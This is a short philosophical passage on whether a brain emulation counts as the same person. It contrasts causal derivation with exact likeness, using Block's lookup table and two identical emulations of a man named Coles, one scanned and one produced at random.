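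Being derived from the original isn't enough either. Coles's signature depended reliably on him, but nobody would call it a person. Most people also wouldn't call a lookup table like Block's a person, even if programmers had worked out every entry from a perfect scan of Coles's brain.

But how a copy was made can matter when likeness is equal. Imagine two emulations that are identical in every number. Technicians made one by scanning Coles's brain, and a program that generates human minds at random produced the other, which matches him exactly by coincidence. Both describe the same conference and miss the same friends. Only the first has any connection with the man who went there, and the only way to identify it would be to find out how each was made.
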